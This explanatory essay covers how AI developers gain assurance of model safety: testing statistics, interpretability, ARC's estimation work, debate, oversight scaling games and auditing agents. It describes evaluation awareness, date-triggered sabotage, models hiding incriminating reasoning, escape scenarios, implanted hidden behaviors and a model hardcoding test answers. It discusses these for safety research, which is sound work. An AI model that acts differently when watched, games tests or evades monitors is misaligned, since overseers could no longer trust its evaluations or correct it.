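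Developers could use the same approach to contain AI agents. A verified gateway could block all traffic to addresses that are not on an approved list, whatever the model outputs. That might have stopped an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if the gateway was the only way out and the list was correct. It would not prevent bad advice or manipulation, because the text itself causes the harm. Programmers also cannot replace a chatbot with an ordinary program, because nobody has written one that handles language nearly as well.

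### Can AI find the proofs?

AI systems are already reducing the labor of writing verification software. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organizers found no wrong answers. But it uses much the same techniques as the other leading tools, including bound propagation and branch-and-bound, so the number of cases it has to check grows in the same way. Developers also write the software only once, not for every model.

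AI systems are also getting better at writing proofs about ordinary programs. In his talk, Tegmark reports success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects rapid improvement.

To reduce the search itself, an AI system would have to find an explanation of the network that allows a shorter proof. In the cubic proof, people found one that made the computation four million times smaller. An AI system might find one for a network too large for people to study.

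Some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety, so no amount of intelligence would find one. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, two classes of problems, NP and coNP, would be the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. Nobody knows whether large language models are among the networks without short proofs. The noise in Gross and colleagues' tiny models is a bad sign, because it suggests that ordinary training leaves behind parts that have no short explanation.

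A small, well-tested program can check every step of an AI-written proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it, which is a great advantage over other AI-written analysis. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that can be checked this way, though the organizers want it to eventually. In one set of problems, where the designers had planted hard-to-find counterexamples, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, gave eight. Even with a perfect checker, a person would still have to read the specification and decide whether it matches what the developer meant.

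## How does evidence from many tests compare with understanding the mechanism?

A proof would cover every input in a set, but nobody can yet prove much about a leading language model. Developers instead rely mostly on statistical coverage, which is evidence from a model's behavior on a large sample of inputs. The main alternative is mechanistic understanding, which is evidence from knowing which internal computations produce that behavior.

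Testing a model on a sample of inputs shows roughly how often it fails on similar inputs. An explanation of the mechanism could also support claims about inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code only when it sees a date after 2028. Testers who never use such a date could run a billion tests without finding the fault. An analyst who found the circuit connecting the date to the sabotage would know about the fault without triggering it.

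### What a clean test run rules out

One genuine failure proves that a model can fail. Interpreting a run with no failures takes some arithmetic. Suppose the model fails on a random input with probability *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants the largest *p* that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

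(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small.

A model that passes 100,000 tests without a failure might still fail in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the tests can't show which is correct. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion, which would still allow a failure every ten days, a developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

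The cost depends on the test. At $3 per million tokens, 3 billion prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $9 million. Conversations like those in a Petri audit cost about $3 each at the same token price, so 3 billion of them would cost about $9 billion. Someone also has to decide which answers are failures. If a judge model raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 tests, people would have to check 3 million transcripts, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each.

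The count also goes back to zero with each new model, because the old results may not carry over.

### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

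Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining bugs are the rare ones. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Testing works well for common failures but becomes impractical for the rare ones that people worry about most. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, illustrates this with a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour on average. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or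 about 400 years with the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

AI developers have one large advantage over these engineers. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the number of tests is limited by money more than by time. But heavy use cancels much of the advantage, as a formula from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, makes clear. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a system fails. If the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is:

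*P* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long as it already has. The formula also works if *t*₀ and *t* count conversations instead of hours. After 100,000 clean tests, the observer should expect an even chance that the next 100,000 conversations will pass without a failure. At 100 million conversations a day, those take 86 seconds. The chance of a full first day without a failure is 0.1%.

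These odds are so poor because the observer has no other reason to think the system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a better starting point, and one possibility is the developer's record. If *n* earlier products of the same process all met the requirement, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer with ten safe models in a row could claim an 11/12, or 92%, chance that the next is safe. This assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

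### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three counts only failures and ignores near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to predict failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers call the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a sample and use the highest values to predict the maximum in a much larger set.

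The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest score should often grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

The table gives an invented example in which a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst prompt in a typical hundred gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in the whole thousand does so once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), so the exponent shrinks by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third of its remaining size with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

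| Number of prompts | Harmful answers to the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer had simply run each of the 1,000 prompts once, it would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and report that 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% for forecasts of the single worst prompt. The average error for the worst prompt was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler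 method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these results rely on the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is a convenient substitute for generating answers and measuring harm in them, because it takes only one pass through the model to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for a telltale word. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether any prompt would get a harmful answer more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well for choices between a safe action and a power-seeking one, though only in multiple-choice questions.

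The total risk can be high even when no prompt is very dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total from samples of 1,000 prompts, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

They never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase in prompts, because checking a larger forecast would cost too much. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli give a reason to doubt this. They argued that experiments can show that a reliability model is wrong, but never that it is right for failures too rare to observe. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any the experiments have checked. Researchers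 have also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's internals instead of from samples.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The rule of three and the forecasts both assume that the tests are a random sample of what users will do. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use test results from one setting to predict failures in another. Users also do new things with more capable models, so last year's conversations may not represent next year's well.

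An average can also hide a kind of use that has barely been tested. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 clean tests are long tasks in which the model works as an agent. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate on those tasks at 3 in 100. If such tasks make up a tenth of real use, that bound matters far more than the overall bound of 3 in 100,000.

Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose prompts at random. They keep changing a prompt until it works, then reuse and share it. A jailbreak that would turn up once in a billion random prompts may appear in thousands of conversations the day after someone posts it online. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. They suggest running small trials with real users to get more representative prompts, and continuing to forecast after release, when the developer can see what users are doing. These steps would help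 with ordinary use, but much less with a determined attacker.

### Does the model behave the same when tested?

Language models, unlike ordinary software, can sometimes detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It could make test results misleading, since a model might behave well only when its input looks like a test.

Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asking it which are tests. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, where tests are probably easier to recognize.

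*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes, the simple classifiers that had outperformed SAEs at Google DeepMind, to the internals of six models. In every model, a probe on the best layer told test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also notes that evaluation awareness seems to grow with model size, and that some developers measure it by what a model represents internally while others use what it writes or does.

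These scores show what models can do, not what they do unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognize a test. It doesn't measure whether a model considers on its own if it is being tested, or acts on its conclusion, because methods for measuring that are still immature. A probe may also score highly by detecting a difference in style between test prompts and real ones that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

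How much evaluation awareness weakens a clean result depends on how the model uses that awareness. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of them. Only 20,000 of the 100,000 clean tests then count, and the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 100,000, which is a modest loss. But a more cautious model might misbehave only when it was almost certain that the conversation was real. It would then behave well in any test that didn't convince it, and the clean results would be almost no evidence of how it behaves with real users. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, but more realistic ones might.

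### Checking every feature

Someone who understood the mechanism would not need the tests to be representative. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic hopes such understanding could support claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim is about the worst case on any input, whereas machine learning normally deals with average behavior on familiar inputs.

Olah suggests checking features instead of inputs. If a model had 1,000 features that could each be on or off, they could combine in 2^1000 ways, far too many to test, but an analyst would have only 1,000 features to examine. If the list of features were complete, it would cover everything the model can represent, including on inputs nobody has tried. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

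One obstacle is that today's feature dictionaries are incomplete, and a missing feature could be the one that matters. Another is that harm may come from a combination of features that are harmless alone, such as knowledge of chemistry and a willingness to help. An analyst would therefore have to study how features interact, and 34 million features form nearly 600 trillion pairs.

Olah hopes that features are organized in ways that let people study them in groups. In image models, researchers have found families of features that do the same job for different angles or colors. Language models seem to have something similar, such as features for a particular word in a particular language. He also thinks that many features probably recur from one model to the next. If they do, each feature that researchers identify would help them understand later models, and they would have to repeat much less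 of the work for each release.

He gives a good reason for starting with small parts rather than looking directly for deception. An image model may detect snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and combine them into a dog's head in a later one. A probe trained to find dog heads would do well on the earlier layer, even though the model hasn't combined the parts yet. Similarly, a researcher who looks for deception may find something that merely tends to accompany it.

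Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. He hopes that if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

### Why Nanda doubts that it will be reliable

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues that people should not expect this much. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that had deprioritized SAE research two months earlier, though he was writing in a personal capacity. He doesn't think current lines of research, in interpretability or any other area, will produce highly reliable ways to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe.

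His case against interpretability, according to a summary of his post, is that the methods make errors, researchers have no correct answers to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. He thinks behavioral tests are no better, because a sufficiently intelligent system can get around them. He also thinks people came to see interpretability as the only reliable approach partly because they judged it less strictly than behavioral tests. He would use both, so that each catches some of what the other misses.

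His strongest point is about absence. We can trust a deception detector only as far as its record on known cases justifies, so a developer that relies on one still depends on statistical evidence. If the detector caught all of 100 deceptions that researchers had implanted, it could still miss up to 3% of similar ones, by the rule of three. It could miss a much larger share of natural deceptions if they look different inside the model.

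Some of the replies to Nanda's post were even less hopeful about interpretability. One commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that a developer might need to convince other people that its model is deceptive, and doubted that evidence from the model's internals would persuade them. A transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor is easier to understand than a pattern of activations, but internals could help an analyst find that transcript. The commenter added that a developer might want to use a model safely even after learning that it was deceptive, and that interpretability offers no obvious help with this.

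Another reply favored reading the model's chain of thought, which works well while models write their reasoning down honestly. OpenAI's experience with Astra, which is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, suggests that developers can't count on models to do so. A LessWrong commenter on the same post suggested using interpretability to check whether the written reasoning matches what the model is doing. Researchers are more likely to manage this than to prove a model honest, because it is a much smaller task.

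Nanda has since acted on his conclusions. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had stopped trying to fully understand models and was working on problems where it could measure success. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", but Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth investing in.

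### Using each to strengthen the other

Even partial understanding can make test results more valuable. Suppose a developer fears that a model has a particular hidden fault. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented figures to show how 100,000 clean tests should change the developer's estimate of the probability that the fault exists.

| Probability before testing | How often the fault would show | Probability after testing |
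|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 27% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 48% |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.5% |

For the rarer fault, the tests make almost no difference. If studying the model's internals reduced the probability that the model has this fault from 50% to 5%, that would be equivalent to about 3 million clean tests. The calculation is valid only if the two kinds of evidence don't share a mistake.

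Experts disagree about how much this helps in practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining sources of evidence would improve confidence, but not dramatically, because the other evidence about software was usually weak too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini later coauthored, found that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages for self-driving cars if their design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins. People have to study a trained language model to get comparable evidence, because nobody chose its weights the way engineers choose much of a car's design.

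Researchers can also use a model's internals to fix a weakness in the tests. In his talk, Nanda described how Anthropic dealt with evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model. Activation steering, a simple method, worked better than more complex ones. It adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations while the model runs, for instance to weaken its internal representation of being tested. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier clean results were partly due to recognizing the test.

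Tests are also an easy way to catch a wrong explanation. An analyst who thinks she knows why a model refuses certain requests can predict which unusual prompts will make it stop refusing. A developer can run thousands of those prompts overnight, and if the model keeps refusing, her explanation is wrong or incomplete.

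## Can a safety method be designed so that more compute gives more assurance?

Developers can use more compute to run more tests, but the extra tests may add little assurance if they are unlike real use or the model detects that it is being tested. Some researchers want methods whose evidence keeps improving as a developer uses more compute.

*The Sweet Lesson*, a 2025 essay, argues that safety researchers should aim for methods that give more assurance as compute increases. The title plays on the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who held that general AI methods that use more compute outperform others. If he is right, the essay argues, more compute will make models more capable without improving safety methods, unless those methods are also designed to improve with compute.

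The essay lists several lines of research in which more compute could give more assurance. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written rules before it answers, and more compute lets it reason for longer. In AI control, a red team acts as an untrustworthy model and a blue team tries to contain it. The longer the teams compete, the better the developer can estimate how often such a model would succeed, for example in stealing its own weights.

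The analogy with Sutton's lesson is weaker than it looks. Compute helps most on tasks where researchers can reliably measure success, because they can then train a system to do better, but nobody can measure safety that reliably.

As a reader of the essay pointed out, "scalable" also has two meanings here. In "scalable oversight", it means extending human supervision to systems more capable than people. In the essay, it means turning compute into assurance. A method can do one without the other. A larger test suite, for example, turns compute into assurance but doesn't help anyone judge an answer no tester understands. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, aims to do both.

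### Where a method ends up

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original 2018 paper on debate. According to *The Sweet Lesson*, he thinks theorists should work out what a safety method would achieve with enough compute and data, and that experiments should then check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice, such as whether training has converged.

The first part matters because some methods get worse as they approach their limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Another reader of the essay described experiments in which the score kept rising while the quality it was meant to measure eventually fell, because the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Larger reward models narrowed the gap between score and quality. More compute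 therefore helped when it was used to improve the reward model, but eventually did harm when it was used to train the language model against it.

A safety method also needs to give developers useful evidence before release, using the compute they have available. Exact verification of a neural network always gives the right answer eventually, but it may take decades.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

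The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has the most ambitious plan for turning compute into assurance. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a catastrophe detector, an AI system that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over a whole range of inputs, then train the model to reduce that probability. A smarter model could fool the detector, a problem ARC treats separately.

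Random sampling is impractical if catastrophes are rare enough, but knowledge of the model's structure could help. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about 3 million samples, whereas random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ to see a single alarm. The result depends heavily on the analysis being right, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

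ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations behind such estimates. An explanation would be written in a formal language, perhaps as long as the list of the model's weights and just as unreadable. One algorithm would find the explanation and another would use it to calculate the estimate, so people wouldn't have to do the labeling and grouping that take so much of their time in circuit analysis.

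ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For any network, it holds, some explanation lets an estimator do at least as well as *N* random samples, using about as much compute as running the network *N* times:

*average squared error* ≤ *V*/*N*

Here *V* is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. The average covers many questions about the network because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question. ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, but hopes to do far better on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

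The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may never assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose an estimator checks 100 of a network's 2*ⁿ* possible inputs, the network outputs 1 on all of them, and the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere. Sampling would put the average output at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2*ⁿ* until an explanation showed why the other inputs should also give 1. This strictness is meant for models that behave differently when the stakes are high. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

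Unless there is a reason to think otherwise, such an estimate can rest on the assumption that most of a network's small irregularities cancel out, whereas Gross and colleagues' proofs have to allow for the worst case.

ARC wants to find the explanation with an algorithm that tracks the model's training and records structure as it forms. It hopes the algorithm will need no more than roughly the compute used for training. That could double the compute a developer needs, but the added amount would remain a steady share of training compute as models grow.

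The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the algorithm has to run during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a model's weights hid its workings that well, no analysis of the finished model would succeed. An outside auditor who received only the final weights might therefore be unable to use ARC's method, and the developer would have to run it during training.

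### How the estimates compare with sampling

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of methods for estimating these probabilities, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose words and word pieces that a model produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so random sampling would probably not produce the chosen output even once.

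Two methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts 1/10,000 as much. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internals. The better one split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then paired the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

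Both approaches beat random sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. This is awkward for ARC because importance sampling, much like red-teaming, works only if a search finds inputs that produce the bad output. Wu and Hilton note that finding such inputs can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a secure hash function, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often that output occurs. Their experiment also covered only outputs of a single token (a word or word piece), on inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. It would be much harder to describe a model carrying out a harmful plan and to estimate the probability of that happening.

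ARC had a clearer success with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output without running the network on any inputs. The algorithm starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and works out how each layer changes them. It also tracks correlations and higher-order statistics, which describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of these takes more compute and usually gives a better estimate in a wide network.

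For networks of fixed depth, the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width, if the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

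The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much compute as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. For events that rare, sampling with the same compute is less accurate than guessing that the probability is zero.

But these networks had random weights, so they had learned no goals or deceptive habits to discover. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve the estimates, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC's *AlgZoo* offers trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as challenging tests of whether someone can fully understand a model. Gemma 3 27B has about 19 million times as many weights as the largest of them.

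The *Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, says that the team does not fully understand even one nontrivial case of using learned structure to improve estimates. ARC has also spent little time on how to handle real users' inputs or on defining the behavior it would train a model towards.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director breaks the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the regularity, which the director gives less than even odds. The director estimates about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, but still considers the plan worth pursuing, partly because of an estimated 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

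### Debates long enough to find the mistake

In a debate, two AI systems take opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Researchers hope the judge can recognize the better case without being able to work out the answer alone.

Suppose one system presents a solution of 1,000 steps that contains a mistake, and the judge has time to check only one step. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check. Doubling the debate to twenty rounds would let the same judge handle a solution of a million steps.

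The theorems about debate assume that both sides play as well as possible, that the judge correctly answers the small questions left at the end, and that the debaters compete with each other. Two copies of the same model might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

Even if the debaters compete, a dishonest one may produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which half of the argument contains the mistake, so more rounds do not help find it. *The Sweet Lesson* cites a newer design, prover-estimator debate, as provably avoiding such problems, but leaves open whether training real models on debate outcomes would lead them to play as the theorems require.

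### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well weaker models oversee stronger ones by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They compared the results with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The table shows the estimated success rates against an opponent rated 400 points above the first overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% of the available points.

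| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues still find it promising because, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra capability than overseers did because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid their changes better.

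The success rates already allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. If the overseer's rating in the game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The next table uses invented ratings for a game that gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. But the final opponent is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. All the steps are the same size.

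| Steps in the chain | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Splitting the task into steps helps a great deal at first. Beyond about six steps, adding more requires more oversight but makes the chain less reliable, because there are more chances to fail. The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but a model that evaded oversight at an early step could help the next one do the same.

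The measured rates are poor estimates of how well oversight would work inside a company. The researchers told the models to play villains, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the models of early 2025 are far behind today's. The experiments also don't test whether more compute gives more assurance in debate, because they varied how capable the players were and kept every debate to three rounds.

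### A predictor that converges

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors proposed a different kind of overseer, called Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a guardrail could block the action if that probability were too high. *The Sweet Lesson* quotes their claim that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers".

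The claim rests on Bayesian prediction. An ideal predictor would consider every theory that might explain its data, weight each by how probable the data make it, and average their predictions:

*P*(harm) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *wᵢ* is the probability of theory *i*, and *pᵢ* is the probability of harm if that theory is true. There are far too many theories to list, so Bengio wants to train neural networks called GFlowNets to sample them in proportion to their probability. With more compute, the average over the samples should come closer to the ideal average.

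The speed of convergence matters. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 10% and predicts a 30% chance. The correct average is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A predictor that had not yet found the second theory would output 0.1%, and the guardrail would allow the action. Convergence guarantees that the predictor eventually reaches the right answer, but the developer can't tell from that guarantee whether it already has.

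Even the ideal answer is correct only relative to the data and the predictor's starting assumptions, and people still have to define "harm". *The Sweet Lesson* leaves open whether GFlowNets would provably converge to the ideal average and how quickly the approximation would improve. Bengio believes the predictor's running costs would be competitive with those of the agent it monitors.

### What researchers have tried on large models

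Of these three designs, only debate has a substantial record of experiments on large language models. Engels and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debates between stronger models improved the judge's accuracy. ARC's published comparisons with sampling stop at four-layer transformers and random networks. Bengio and his coauthors proposed a predictor but did not present a working one for a leading model.

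Dictionary learning, also on the essay's list, has the best measurements of the effect of extra compute. However, Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-4 suggest that larger dictionaries alone would not eliminate all of the error.

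## Can AI systems do the analysis that people used to do?

Much of the human work in assurance is deciding what to try next and interpreting the results. An AI analyst is an AI agent that does both by forming hypotheses about a model, running experiments on it and reporting conclusions. If AI analysts were as good as skilled people, many labor-bound methods would become compute-scaled, and a developer could run a thousand analysts on a new model on its first day.

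*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes agents that choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding programs as an investigation proceeds. According to the review, a model should have difficulty hiding deception from an agent that uses these tools well enough. In 2026, researchers tested agents on tasks ranging from small puzzles with known answers to open research questions.

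### Finding a behavior that a model hides

Anthropic's 2025 auditing agents had only a handful of altered models to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all made by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions of each behavior by combining two ways of implanting it, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it, and two ways of training the model not to confess.

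The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made up to ten guesses about the behavior. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
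|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In their original announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% for ordinary chat. The three best tools all make the model write something other than a normal answer, where its training not to confess may have less effect. In text completion, the model continues raw text. Another tool has it write what a user might say next. In prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words the agent supplied. The helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool, and without it the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

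One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favoritism.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools without the agent, by having a judge model that knew the right answer look for it in each tool's output. Tools that revealed the answer often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent never used the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model being tested would probably have said anyway.

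Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering, a form of activation steering, often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. When the agent could read Petri transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. The standard Petri seeds mostly concern sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviors.

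In some runs the agent had the right evidence but did not recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. An SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already suspects this kind of cheating can see the connection, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

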